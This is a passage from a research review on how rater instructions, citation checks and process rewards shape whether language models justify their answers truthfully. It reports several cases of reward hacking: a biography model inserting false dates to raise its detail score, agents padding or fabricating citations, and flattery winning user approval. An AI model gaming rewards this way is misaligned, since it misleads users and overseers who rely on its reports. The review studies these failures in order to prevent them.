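Han and colleagues report that the average helpfulness score fell 16%, from 1.53 to 1.28. The percentage means little because the zero point of such a score is arbitrary. The loss is modest. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 means raters would prefer the answer from the model trained without hearts about 56% of the time.

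The heart-predicting reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, which is a more serious problem for rewarding justification. Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. They didn't measure whether the chatbot's false claims became more common or more convincing, so their experiment doesn't show that training on this reward produces falsehoods.

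A second Meta team had similar trouble with thumbs-up ratings while building social chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026, *CharacterFlywheel*). Users tended to skip the thumbs-up when the model asked a clarifying question and give it to the concrete answer that followed, so a model predicting thumbs-ups favoured long answers over questions. Users also gave it at the end of conversations, where flattery is common, and the team connects this to the problem in ChatGPT. The team used these signals only to help rank sampled answers when choosing training examples, not as direct rewards in reinforcement learning.

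Users may not correct the problem over time, either. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises research in which people trusted flattering models more and considered them less biased. If so, users' approval will not reliably fall when a model becomes less truthful.

Paid raters are an improvement only if they are asked to judge the right thing. Nie and colleagues took their main reward from trained annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. In one version, the reward model fitted to user conversations scored the new chatbot's replies higher about 71% of the time, while real users' engagement fell. The annotators had more training and supervision than users do, but they weren't asked to judge whether a reply was well supported.

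## Rater instructions that ask for support and for written reasons

The simplest way to change what raters reward is to tell them what to look for. NVIDIA has published the rater guidelines for two of its preference datasets. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang and colleagues) includes the first set. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which followed about five months later with more than 40,000 further comparisons, includes a longer set.

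Unlike GopherCite's, neither set includes a separate rating for whether an answer's evidence supports its claims. But NVIDIA had to make choices that anyone adding such a rating would face, such as how to break ties and whether raters must explain their ratings.

### Correctness and honest doubt

When criteria conflicted, HelpSteer2 raters prioritized following the user's request, then correctness, formatting and clarity, in that order. Raters could search the web if unsure of a fact. For a question with no definite answer, "the response which expresses uncertainty should be preferred". The HelpSteer3 rule is nearly the same but adds the word "generally".

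This rule protects hedging only when nobody could answer the question definitively. Often a definite answer exists but the model doesn't know it, and the rule then doesn't protect an honest hedge. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, covers that case. The February 2025 version ranks responses from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Raters can apply this ranking only if they know which answers are right.

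The HelpSteer3 guidelines also include an example about the winner of football's Euro 2024. One answer correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, while the other names England and gets both details right. Under the guidelines, raters should prefer the first. This makes sense for a user who wanted to know the winner, but it means false supporting details lower an answer's rating only a little when its conclusion is right.

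### Scoring separate qualities before choosing

NVIDIA's raters scored each of two answers on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and length before comparing them. HelpSteer3 added checkboxes for faults such as missing information, contradictions and unchallenged false premises. A rater who has just marked an answer as incorrect may find it harder to choose that answer for its fluent style.

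*DMoERM* (Quan, 2024) tested whether annotators agree more often when they score individual qualities before choosing the better answer. Quan randomly divided 200 pairs of answers to creative writing prompts into two groups. For one group, three annotators chose the better answer directly. For the other, they first scored each answer on how well it matched the request and on its expressiveness, readability, richness and logic, then made an overall choice. Annotators agreed more often on the individual qualities than they did when choosing directly, and scoring first also raised agreement on the overall choice.

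The experiment was small, and annotators who consider the same five qualities may agree more often without noticing more errors. Creative writing also has few facts to check. Hosking and colleagues found that raters asked about separate faults can still let an overall impression affect every mark.

Quan then built a reward model along the same lines. For role-play conversations, a model trained only on overall preferences predicted 56% of held-out choices. He trained separate scorers for six qualities on labels from a chatbot, then trained a small network on more of the human preferences to combine their scores. The combined model predicted 68%. Part of the gain may come from the extra human data, but the result suggests that an overall preference is easier to learn from its parts.

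Separate scores don't fully determine which answer raters prefer. In HelpSteer2, the difference between two answers' helpfulness scores correlated with raters' preferences at 0.90, but when the scores were equal, raters still consistently preferred one answer 45.5% of the time. So adding a score for support would help only partly if raters could still decide close cases on other grounds.

### Who wins a tie

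Wang and colleagues did not let HelpSteer2 raters choose a tie, so that the raters would look closely at small differences. If two answers seemed tied in every other respect, raters were to choose the shorter one. HelpSteer3 kept this rule.

The rule of choosing the shorter answer in a tie discourages padding, but it can also count against justification, because giving reasons usually makes an answer longer. Both sets of guidelines favour explanations that make an answer clearer, so a rater who finds the reasons useful would not need the tie rule. A rater who can't follow the reasons might see a tie and choose the shorter answer.

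An invented example shows how much this could matter. A confident answer with no reasons is right 60% of the time, and a justified answer is right 75% of the time, independently of the first. Raters catch an error in a wrong answer with probability d. If they catch an error in only one answer, they choose the other. Otherwise, they choose the justified answer with probability t.

Raters catch an error only in the confident answer with probability 0.4d × (1 − 0.25d), and only in the justified answer with probability 0.25d × (1 − 0.4d). If d is 0.2, these probabilities are 7.6% and 4.6%, so the tie rule decides the remaining 87.8% of pairs. If t is 0.3, the justified answer wins 7.6% + 0.3 × 87.8%, or about 34% of comparisons.

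| Errors caught (d) | Ties won by the justified answer (t) | Comparisons won by the justified answer | Comparisons won by a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 34% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 45% | 87% |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 69% | 74% |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 68% | 88% |

Whether justified answers win depends more on the tie rule than on how well raters check. With t at 0.3, the justified answer loses most comparisons even though it is more often right, so a policy would learn to leave out its reasons. Even if raters caught every error, the justified answer would win only 46.5% of the time, because both answers are right or both are wrong in 55% of pairs, and the tie rule decides those pairs.

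But checking has more effect than the tie rule on whether the winning answer is true. Raising d from 0.2 to 0.9 increases the share of comparisons won by a correct answer from 70% to 87%. Changing the tie rule instead raises it only to 74%.

A generous tie rule is also easy to exploit. Suppose a policy attaches reasons that don't improve its accuracy, so its "justified" answers are right only 60% of the time. With d at 0.2 and t at 0.7, they would still win 67% of comparisons, almost as many as genuinely justified answers. A safer rule would favour an answer only if the rater had checked at least one of its reasons and found that it supported the conclusion.

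Tie rules also affect which comparisons are kept for training. NVIDIA excluded the 22% of HelpSteer2 pairs that averaged out to no overall preference. Raters' choices tend to cancel out in this way when they break ties by personal taste, whereas a shared rule produces a consistent preference that keeps the pair in the data.

But the written rule doesn't by itself determine what a reward model learns. A reward model trained on HelpSteer3's English data preferred a concise correct answer to a concise wrong one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong answer was longer. The model had learned to favour length even though its raters were supposed to choose the shorter answer in a tie. For a model trained on the multilingual data, the rate fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. Raters for that data followed much the same guidelines but worked for a different company on different prompts.

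### Noting the evidence before the verdict

A rater who picks a winner first may then look for reasons to support that choice. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested a way to prevent this in AI judges. The judges compared two summaries of the same document, one by a language model and one by older software that extracts sentences from the text.

In the Proof-Before-Preference protocol, a judge first writes short notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, citing passages from the document. The judge cannot change these notes afterwards and scores each summary using only them. The weighted scores determine the ranking.

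To test whether judges relied on the texts, the researchers kept the summaries the same and changed their labels. They hid the labels, showed which summary came from a language model, swapped the labels, or added an official-looking badge that carried no information. In a final condition, they swapped the labels and then revealed the true ones. A judge that relied only on the texts would give the same ranking and similar reasons each time.

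Ordinary judges' rankings and explanations shifted towards the labels. Signs of length and confidence also swayed the judges, even when the two summaries were identical. Judges were markedly more stable with Proof-Before-Preference than when they chose directly or reasoned through the same four criteria without first settling on the evidence.

A judge could be stable but inaccurate, though, if it cited a misleading passage in its notes and then reached the same wrong verdict every time. The experiment also didn't include human raters, who might benefit in the same way. A developer could easily test this by hiding the preference buttons until the rater has pasted in a passage and noted what it supports.

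Raters for NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset score each answer and explain its helpfulness score before they rank the two. But their reason for the ranking must begin with the verdict, in a form such as "@Response 1 is slightly better than @Response 2". It must also leave out any links they used to check facts, so readers of the dataset can't see which sources they consulted.

In HelpSteer2, where raters had almost no instructions on format, 57.6% of the written reasons stated the verdict only in the first sentence and 7.3% only in the last. People often put their conclusion first when they write up their reasons, so this doesn't show that raters decided before looking at the evidence.

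### What raters write

Written reasons can show why raters preferred an answer. Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify the reasons in HelpSteer2, which averaged about four sentences each. By the model's classification, raters discussed correctness or completeness in 61% of the reasons, how informative an answer was in 64%, and how well supported it was in only 13%. The low figure is unsurprising because raters had no instruction to judge support, and many of the answers may have cited little evidence.

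Raters rarely mentioned style in their reasons. Persuasiveness came up in 1.0% of them and an authoritative tone in 0.3%. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that their guidelines had kept raters focused on substance. This is weak evidence, because a rater's stated reasons, like a model's, may not reflect what influenced the judgment. Raters can be swayed by a confident tone without noticing it, or they can notice it and leave it out because they know it isn't a good reason.

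The reasons are still useful for checking the data. If a justified answer lost, the rater's comment might show whether it contained a factual error or was just too long. NVIDIA made such checks harder in HelpSteer3 by limiting reasons to one or two sentences, which cut their average length from 483 characters to 215.

### Training on written reasons

Developers can also train a reward model to write reasons. Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model to compare two answers by writing a rater's explanation and then the verdict. They scored it on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two answers.

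| Training method | Overall | Subtle chat comparisons | Maths and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two answers, with raters' reasons | 88.1 | 82.2 | 84.9 |
| Compare two answers, with labels only | 90.0 | 80.0 | 90.9 |
| Best model that scores each answer separately | 94.1 | 85.7 | 98.1 |

The first two rows give the fairest comparison, because the best model also used raters' helpfulness scores and a different training method. Learning to write reasons slightly improved the model's performance on subtle chat comparisons but made it worse at maths and code. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model may find better grounds for a preference on its own than people's explanations provide. They also caution that they had only about 6,600 tasks and that more structured reasons might have worked better.

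Wang and colleagues stopped using RewardBench in their HelpSteer3 work, partly because its correct and incorrect maths answers are formatted differently. That could affect the maths and code scores, where most of the loss occurred.

Machine-written reasons have produced better results. In *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) had a 7-billion-parameter model compare each pair of answers several times, writing a reason and a verdict each time. They then trained it to prefer judgements whose verdicts matched the human label over those that didn't. It predicted 72.4% of preferences on creative writing, compared with 69.4% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same data. The two were about equal on maths and code.

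Written reasons helped most when the training data were misleading. Ye and colleagues rewrote some training pairs so that the better maths answer was always longer or always in a particular format, then tested the judges on pairs with the opposite pattern. When more than about a third of the training pairs had the length bias, or a fifth had the format bias, a judge trained to write reasons did significantly better than one trained to give only verdicts. On ordinary test pairs, writing reasons made little difference.

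Part of the contrast with HelpSteer2 may come from how the models learned. NVIDIA trained its model to imitate raters' reasons. When Ye and colleagues trained their model only to imitate correct judgements, it scored 64.2% on maths, barely above the untrained model's 63.4%. When it could also learn from wrong judgements, it reached 85.0%. They suspect that imitation teaches a model the phrases common to good judgements, but not when each phrase applies.

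HelpSteer3 offers some support for this explanation. NVIDIA trained another set of reward models to write a critique before scoring, and rewarded them for matching the human scores, not the raters' words. The best of these models got 84.2% of comparisons right on RM-Bench, a newer test, compared with 82.4% for the best ordinary reward model. The critique-writing models also started from a different model and used over 100 times as much computing power to judge an answer, so the critiques may not explain the whole gain.

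Better verdicts don't guarantee better reasons. Ye and colleagues trained a judge by rewarding only its verdicts. As the judge became more accurate, its reasons became more accurate too, but they matched its verdicts less often. For example, a maths question asked how many metres of line soldiers must lay per day to finish on time. One answer correctly gave 475, and the other gave 700 because of an arithmetic error. The judge picked the correct answer but called the wrong one "straightforward and accurate" and never mentioned the error.

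Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, used reasons to train the policy itself. A model saw which answer had won and wrote an explanation. The researchers then added the explanation to direct preference optimization, so that the policy maximised

ln(probability of the recorded preference) + γ × ln(probability of the written reason)

where γ sets how much the reasons count. On one dataset, a policy trained this way needed 3,000 examples to beat its starting model about 60% of the time, according to GPT-4o. Without reasons, it needed about 9,000. The content of the reasons mattered a great deal. When the researchers shuffled them so that each one belonged to a different pair, the resulting policy won less than 1% of comparisons against one trained on the original reasons.

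These results don't show that the policy justified its answers better. Its answers were, on average, less than a fifth as long as those of the policy trained without reasons. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose only from 34.9% to 35.7%. The policy also learned faster from general explanations, which tended to praise clarity or conciseness, than from detailed ones. A policy that learns to favor conciseness may drop the steps a reader needs to check its work.

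The machine-written reasons may also misstate why the rater chose an answer, because the model that writes them is given only the winning answer. If a confident tone won the rater over, the model may supply a more respectable explanation, and training will then treat a bad preference as a well-reasoned one.

### Skipping, effort and pay

Some raters will not know enough to judge how well an answer is supported. Wang and colleagues let HelpSteer2 raters skip tasks they couldn't judge effectively. Raters could also reject both answers. In one example from the guidelines, a user asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 p.m. in San Francisco. The two answers, 8 p.m. and 10 p.m., are both wrong, so raters should prefer neither.

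HelpSteer3 raters had to skip certain categories of task, including requests for medical, legal or financial advice and questions that depended on events after July 2024. NVIDIA sent coding tasks to people with software engineering experience and science tasks to people with relevant degrees. Both practices should reduce guessing, but skipping tasks also removes many questions on which people most need well-supported answers, so a reward model trained on the remaining data has to generalise to them.

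By contrast, TechCrunch reported in December 2024 that Google no longer let contractors rating its Gemini models skip prompts just because they lacked the expertise. They had to rate the parts they understood and add a note about what they didn't know. The note would be useful if developers gave the rating less weight, but if they train the reward model only on the preferences, the rating counts as much as an expert's.

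Extra work can discourage raters from reporting errors. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to review figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. Participants who had to supply the correct figure whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to flag errors. Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who were favourable towards it.

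The participants were checking numbers rather than comparing answers, but a rating form could easily create the same incentive. If raters must write an explanation only when they mark a claim as unsupported, "supported" becomes the easier choice. NVIDIA's forms avoid the most obvious version of this problem by asking for a reason whatever the score. But describing a specific error usually takes more work than praising an answer in general terms, so raters need enough time to do it.

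Outsiders know little about how much time raters get. Wang and colleagues report that more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions worked on HelpSteer3. NVIDIA says its supplier Translated, which managed the multilingual raters, paid active workers at least their local minimum wage. It says Scale AI, the supplier that managed the rest, set pay according to the project, the skills required and local living costs, but it doesn't give hourly rates for Scale AI's workers.

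Press reports are less favourable. In 2025, the *Guardian* described raters of Google's AI products who complained of growing pressure, including one whose time limit for each task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15. Short time limits make it especially hard to judge support, because raters have to open and read the sources. In 2023, *Time* reported that an OpenAI contractor had paid workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour to label violent and abusive text. Those labels were for a safety filter, not for preference data, so they are not direct evidence of how OpenAI's raters judged answers.

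### Whether the instruction changes the trained model

None of these experiments tested how an instruction to reward justification affects the trained policy. Quan changed the rating procedure but measured only its effect on agreement. He also trained policies, but to compare reward models. Just and colleagues measured trained policies, but they added reasons to existing preferences instead of changing the raters' instructions. NVIDIA trained policies on both of its datasets, but each dataset had one set of guidelines for general questions, and the main tests measured overall quality.

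The closest evidence comes from HelpSteer3's programming tasks, where NVIDIA told raters to consider whether the code was correct, had enough comments to be readable, and followed a standard style. Comments are a simple form of justification because a reader can use them to see what each part of a program is for.

A reward model trained only on these ratings chose the correct answer on RM-Bench 94.0% of the time when that answer was also the longer or better formatted one. When the wrong answer had those advantages, accuracy fell to 52.2%, close to chance. Wang and colleagues think the instructions about comments and style contributed to this pattern. The programming tasks also had different prompts and raters, so the instructions may not be the main cause. Still, the result is a warning that raters asked to reward visible explanation may do so whether or not the answer is correct.

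A direct test would give two groups of similar raters the same pairs of answers, the same sources and the same amount of time. Only one group would have to check a reason and favour the answer that reason supported. Researchers would then train a policy on each group's choices and have experts check the claims in both policies' answers. Counting reasons would not be enough, because a policy could score well by adding reasons that don't support its claims.

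## Rewarding answers for quoting and citing sources

Developers can have a model quote or cite sources, then show those sources to raters and reward answers that the sources support. Raters then judge whether a passage supports a claim, which usually takes less time and expertise than finding out whether the claim is true.

### WebGPT

At OpenAI, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) made an early attempt at this in *WebGPT*, training GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. While reading a page, the model could issue a command to save a passage as a quote, along with the page's title and domain name. When it finished browsing, it wrote an answer from the saved passages. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

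Contractors demonstrated the task about 6,000 times and compared about 21,500 pairs of answers. Their instructions called for relevant, coherent answers supported by trustworthy references. The best version of the system wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one the reward model scored highest. Raters preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' 56% of the time. A new group of contractors, who saw the answers without references, preferred the system's answers to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

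The raters also recorded more detailed judgements, but the team trained only on their overall choices. Nakano and colleagues warned that this gives a model an incentive to cherry-pick references that raters will find convincing, even if they misrepresent the wider evidence. They saw early signs of this in how the system usually accepted a question's assumptions. They also worried that users might rely too much on its answers because citations made them look more authoritative.

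### GopherCite's quotations

DeepMind's GopherCite, released a few months later, had raters judge separately whether the evidence supported the answer. It wrote each answer as a claim, the title of a document and a quotation from that document. The software allowed only quotations that appeared word for word in one of the retrieved web pages. This kept the system from inventing quotations, which the reading model trained by Wen and colleagues did, but GopherCite could still choose misleading ones.

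Raters judged GopherCite's answers on plausibility and support, and some answers passed only one of these tests. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit that does. It quoted a page that supports this claim, but the claim doesn't answer the question. When asked on what day the pubs ran dry in a poem, it gave a plausible exact date but quoted lines that contain no date.

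Menick and colleagues trained the reward model on 33,242 pairs of answers. They gave equal weight in training to predicting raters' preferences and predicting whether an answer was both plausible and supported, but they used only the preference score as the reward. The judgements of support therefore affected the reward only through the reward model's training. The raters and the reward model had the quotation but not the rest of the page, so neither could reliably detect when a quotation was out of context.

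On 115 short factual questions, raters judged 80% of GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported, compared with 83.5% of reference answers written by people. On 121 questions that called for an explanation, 67% of GopherCite's answers met this standard. Much of this success came from choosing among many samples. On the factual questions, the model's first answer met the standard 50% of the time before reinforcement learning and 61% afterwards. Choosing the highest-scoring of 64 answers from the model without reinforcement learning raised its rate to 80%.

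GopherCite could also reply "I don't know" when its best answer scored below a threshold. When it declined about 30% of questions, the share of good answers among the rest rose above 90% for factual questions and above 80% for explanations. The threshold only filters finished answers and doesn't train the model to detect when its answers may be wrong.

### Supported answers that are false

GopherCite did much worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Raters found 59% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan.

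Raters' comments suggest that they knew such answers weren't literally true. The requirement to quote also made true answers harder to give, because few web pages state that Red Bull does not make people grow wings. A false answer with a quotation can therefore beat a true answer without one. Menick and colleagues also point out that a quotation could hardly support the claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher, since the evidence is the full list of presidents and their occupations.

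WebGPT's answers to TruthfulQA were true and informative 54% of the time. Its raters were told to favour trustworthy sources, which may explain part of the difference between the two teams' results, though the teams also used different evaluation procedures. Even so, WebGPT sometimes quoted highly unreliable pages.

An accurate quotation from a trustworthy source can also mislead, for example when an answer quotes a study without mentioning that several others failed to replicate it. A rater who sees only the quotation can't know this, so rewarding answers for supporting quotations leaves some incentive to cherry-pick. Menick and colleagues suggest having a second model look for quotations against the claim.

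### Whether people reward citations or support

More recent preference data show how people treat citations when they aren't asked to judge separately whether the sources support the answer. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, where 102 researchers chose between model-written answers to scientific questions. Both answers in each comparison drew on the same retrieved papers, which the researchers could access.

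The analysis separated the number of citations from their variety. It measured variety as

−Σ pᵢ × log₂(pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. Four citations to four different papers score 2. If three of the four go to the same paper, the score is 0.81.

With other features such as length held constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in variety raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase in total citations lowered it by 3.5 points. These effects are small. At a fixed level of variety, extra citations tend to repeat the same papers, so the negative effect doesn't mean that researchers dislike additional sources. Citing a new paper usually raises both measures, so the two effects would partly cancel out.

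The same pattern appeared in 169 comparisons from another dataset, ResearchQA, with larger effects (+11.7 and −6.5 points). People there also marked answers down when in-text citations didn't match the reference list, a fault they could spot without opening a source.

Hou and colleagues also asked four AI judges to compare the SciArena answers. The judges couldn't open the sources, yet variety raised an answer's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 points, about three to four times as much as it did with people. The team also tampered with reference lists in ResearchQA. Scrambling the words in titles or changing publication years made judges 5.9 to 20.1 points less likely to prefer an answer, while attaching web addresses to the wrong titles made them only 2 to 4 points less likely. Every judge penalised incorrect past years more than future years, although a paper can't have been published in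 the future. The judges reacted to how references looked, but their reactions were a poor guide to whether the references were valid.

Members of the public seem to reward citations more freely. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from visitors comparing chatbots that could search the web. Answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, the team had a language model split the answers into claims and check each claim against the page it cited. They added the numbers of supporting, irrelevant and contradicting citations to a Bradley-Terry model of the votes.

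Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so the two were associated with almost the same advantage. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. In many of the irrelevant citations, the page covered a related topic or said slightly less than the claim, so a reader would have had to open the page and read it closely to notice the problem.

The two studies disagree less than they appear to. Miroyan and colleagues did not separate the number of citations from their variety, so part of the advantage they found may come from answers that drew on more sources. Their voters were also members of the public asking their own questions, not researchers. Hou and colleagues did not check whether the sources supported the claims, so the researchers in their study may have been just as easily impressed by irrelevant sources. Both analyses are correlational, and systems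 that cite more may also be better in other ways.

A reward model fitted to votes like those in Search Arena could easily learn to reward padding answers with citations. Naboulsi tested an extreme case, a preference model that was given only surface features of citations and no information about whether the cited works existed. It scored the output of models from later training stages higher than that of base models 86% of the time, mainly because the later models cited more, although they also fabricated far more of their citations.

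Checking that each source exists would catch these fabrications, but the check can be wrong. When the web search behind Naboulsi's AI judge deteriorated, the judge counted some real works as fabricated because it couldn't confirm them. A reward with the same fault would teach a model to avoid obscure sources, even when they are the best evidence. An existence check would also miss answers that cite a real source for a claim the source doesn't support.

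### Scoring claims one at a time

A reward can address irrelevant citations by checking each claim against the evidence. In *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2026), the task was to summarise what happened during a patient's hospital stay, using the patient's records. The team had a model write eight summaries for each prompt and split them into claims. A verifier then searched the records for relevant evidence and gave each claim one of three labels. Either the evidence supported the claim, contradicted it, or didn't settle it. (The study calls contradicted claims "Not Supported".)

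If S, C and U are the numbers of supported, contradicted and unsettled claims, and n is their total, a summary's score was

S − 3C − 0.5U + 0.25 × min(n, 12)

minus penalties for repetition and for remarks about the summary itself. The last term rewards coverage, meaning the amount of checkable information in a summary, up to 12 claims.

An invented example shows why coverage matters. One summary makes twelve claims, of which ten are supported, one is contradicted and one is unsettled. Another makes four, all supported. A score based on the share of bad claims would favour the short summary, and a model trained on it would learn to make few claims. The study's formula favours the long summary, which scores 9.5, over the short one, which scores 5.

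A summary could also raise its score by listing trivial facts from the records, because the formula adds at least one point for each supported claim, with no upper limit. Liu and colleagues therefore kept a pair for training only if the two summaries differed by at most six claims, which would exclude the example pair. The better summary also had to score at least two points higher and contain no more than two claims that the verifier labelled contradicted. The worse one had to contain at least one claim labelled contradicted with high confidence.

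These rules were necessary because the verifier was unreliable. Even its high-confidence labels were correct only about 29% of the time, against a base rate of about 8%. But errors on single claims matter less when one summary has several more claims labelled contradicted than the other. In the 1,513 pairs that the team kept, the better summary had an average of 0.5 such claims and the worse one 4.8.

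Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on these pairs with direct preference optimization and tested it on 120 prompts from 20 new patients. They scored the results with the original verifier and with GPT-4o, which they had not used in training.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted claims, original verifier | 10.7% | 1.9% |
| Contradicted claims, GPT-4o | 11.6% | 6.4% |
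| Supported claims per summary, GPT-4o | 12.0 | 14.6 |
| Average length in characters | 1,855 | 2,159 |

The model's summaries became longer and contained more supported claims, so it did not improve by saying less. The gain was much larger according to the verifier that had chosen the training pairs than according to GPT-4o, which suggests that the model partly learned to suit that verifier. GPT-4o's figures are the safer estimate, though it judged claims against a different selection of evidence.

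Two researchers who specialise in medical text, but are not practising clinicians, also compared 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which model wrote which. Of their 100 judgements, 56 favoured the trained model for factual faithfulness and 18 favoured the original. They also favoured the trained model more often than the original for preserving important medical information.

To test the coverage rules, Liu and colleagues trained further models without them. The preferred summaries in the new training pairs averaged 1.6 fewer claims than the rejected ones. GPT-4o classified 8.6% of the resulting models' claims as contradicted, compared with 7.4% for matched models trained with the rules. The models trained without the rules also repeated themselves about five times as much and made fewer supported claims. Liu and colleagues also removed the penalties for repetition, so the results don't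 isolate the effect of rewarding coverage.

The improvement was smaller on 1,000 patients in a later dataset from the same hospital. By GPT-4o's count, contradicted claims fell from 11.2% to 10.2%, and supported claims rose from 81.7% to 85.0%. The number of claims per summary hardly changed.

Rewarding checkable detail can fail badly if the reward for accuracy is too weak. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes a model trained to write biographies, with a reward that combined separate scores for detail and correctness. During training, its detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96 while its correctness score fell from 0.23 to 0.11. The model learned to add exact dates, institutions and award years in brackets, many of them false, because each one counted as another verifiable claim. The total reward still looked good, so a developer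 monitoring only the total would have missed the problem.

### Citation rewards for research agents

Research agents are language models that search for information over many steps and then write a report with citations. Developers now often train them with rewards that have several parts. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave 50% of the reward's weight to how well a report covered a list of required points, 20% to citation quality, 20% to format and 10% to use of the search tools.

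Citation quality is usually measured by precision, roughly the share of citations that support the claims they accompany, and recall, the share of claims that have a supporting citation. Rewarding precision alone would favour a report that cites one safe claim and leaves nine without a source. If only recall were rewarded, a model could attach extra citations to every claim to raise the chance that one fits. A report with one claim and one good citation would get full marks on both measures, so the reward for covering the required points is also needed.

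The table shows citation scores on a benchmark of scientific questions, as reported in *DEEPRUBRIC*. DR Tulu is an earlier open research agent of the same size.

| Agent | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| DeepRubric, before reinforcement learning | 83.9 | 61.6 |
| DeepRubric, after 140 steps | 91.5 | 72.2 |
| DR Tulu, before reinforcement learning | 65.3 | 51.6 |
| DR Tulu, after 1,000 steps | 90.6 | 76.1 |
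| DR Tulu, after 1,900 steps | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 77.4 | 43.1 |

Both open agents cited much better after reinforcement learning. Part of the gain may come from the other rewards, because DeepRubric's comparisons kept the weights the same and changed only how the list of required points was built. Recall also remained well below precision, so many claims still lacked adequate support. Between 1,000 and 1,900 steps, DR Tulu's score for covering required points rose from 84.8 to 89.6, while both citation scores slipped. The drop is small and could be noise, but it would also be expected if an agent earned more reward by adding content than by citing it carefully.

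When a question has a short, known answer, the reward can give credit for citations only if the answer is right. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) used questions that combine many clues, such as which bridge had a designer who was born in a certain town and later taught at a certain university. An agent could guess the bridge from one clue, ignore the rest, and still receive the full reward if only the final answer counted.

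Zhang and colleagues had a language model turn each question into a list of facts to establish. A fact counted if the agent named the people, places or things involved, if the pages it cited supported the fact, and if a chain of other supported facts linked it to the final answer. The reward was

correct × (0.7 + 0.3 × F)

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and F is the number of facts established divided by the highest number in any attempt at the same question. A right answer with half as many established facts as the best attempt earns 0.85. A wrong answer earns nothing, however well it cites.

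Each part of the design prevented one way of exploiting the reward. The judge read at most 20 cited pages, so an agent couldn't earn more by citing everything it found. Without the check for a chain, agents learned to find things that matched single clues but had nothing to do with the answer. This lowered a 4-billion-parameter agent's accuracy on BrowseComp, a difficult set of search questions, from 17.5% to 15.1%. It fell to 13.3% when wrong answers could also earn the citation reward, because early in training the agent sometimes learned from well-cited mistakes.

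A 30-billion-parameter agent trained this way answered 24.8% of BrowseComp questions correctly, compared with 18.9% for one rewarded only for right answers. On questions that all the agents solved, which had about ten facts each, the cited pages supported an average of 6.2 facts before reinforcement learning, 5.3 after training with rewards only for right answers, and 6.6 when the citation reward was added. Even with that reward, only 5.2 facts formed a chain to the answer, so about half of a typical question still lacked a complete justification.

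An agent can also pad its research by opening many pages that repeat the same information. *Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by rewarding evidence as the agent finds it. For each requirement for the report, a language model keeps a list of the supporting points found so far. A new page earns credit only for what it adds to the list, and the search that led to the page shares the credit. Across four benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter agent trained this way averaged 61.7 for overall report quality, compared with 58.2 when only the finished report was rewarded. An agent that gathers good evidence can still attach it to the wrong claim, so the reward for the finished report has to depend on citation accuracy as well.

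## Rewarding sound steps as well as the right answer

An outcome reward can give credit for a right answer reached by bad reasoning. For example, a model asked to add up the primes below 20 might wrongly include 1 and 9 and omit 3 and 7, but still get the correct sum of 77 because the two errors cancel. Training on this reward then makes the whole response more likely, including the errors.

*Checking the Checkers*, a 2026 review of errors in automatic rewards, treats a right answer from flawed steps as a false positive only if the reward is meant to reflect valid reasoning. That condition is met when the goal is justified answers, so an outcome reward that credits such an answer is then in error.

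### The first experiments with labelled steps

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) measured wrong answers and wrong reasoning separately. They trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They trained some versions to imitate GSM8K's human-written solutions. They gave others only five worked examples, then trained them on the models' own solutions that reached the right answer. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions to a problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked one.

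The team trained two kinds of reward model. One learned from outcomes, so every step of a solution got the same label, based on whether the final answer was right. The other also learned from people, who compared the model's solution with a reference solution and marked the first major mistake. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. After dropping unreliable annotators and ambiguous problems, the team had 1,560 solutions with 9,856 labelled steps.

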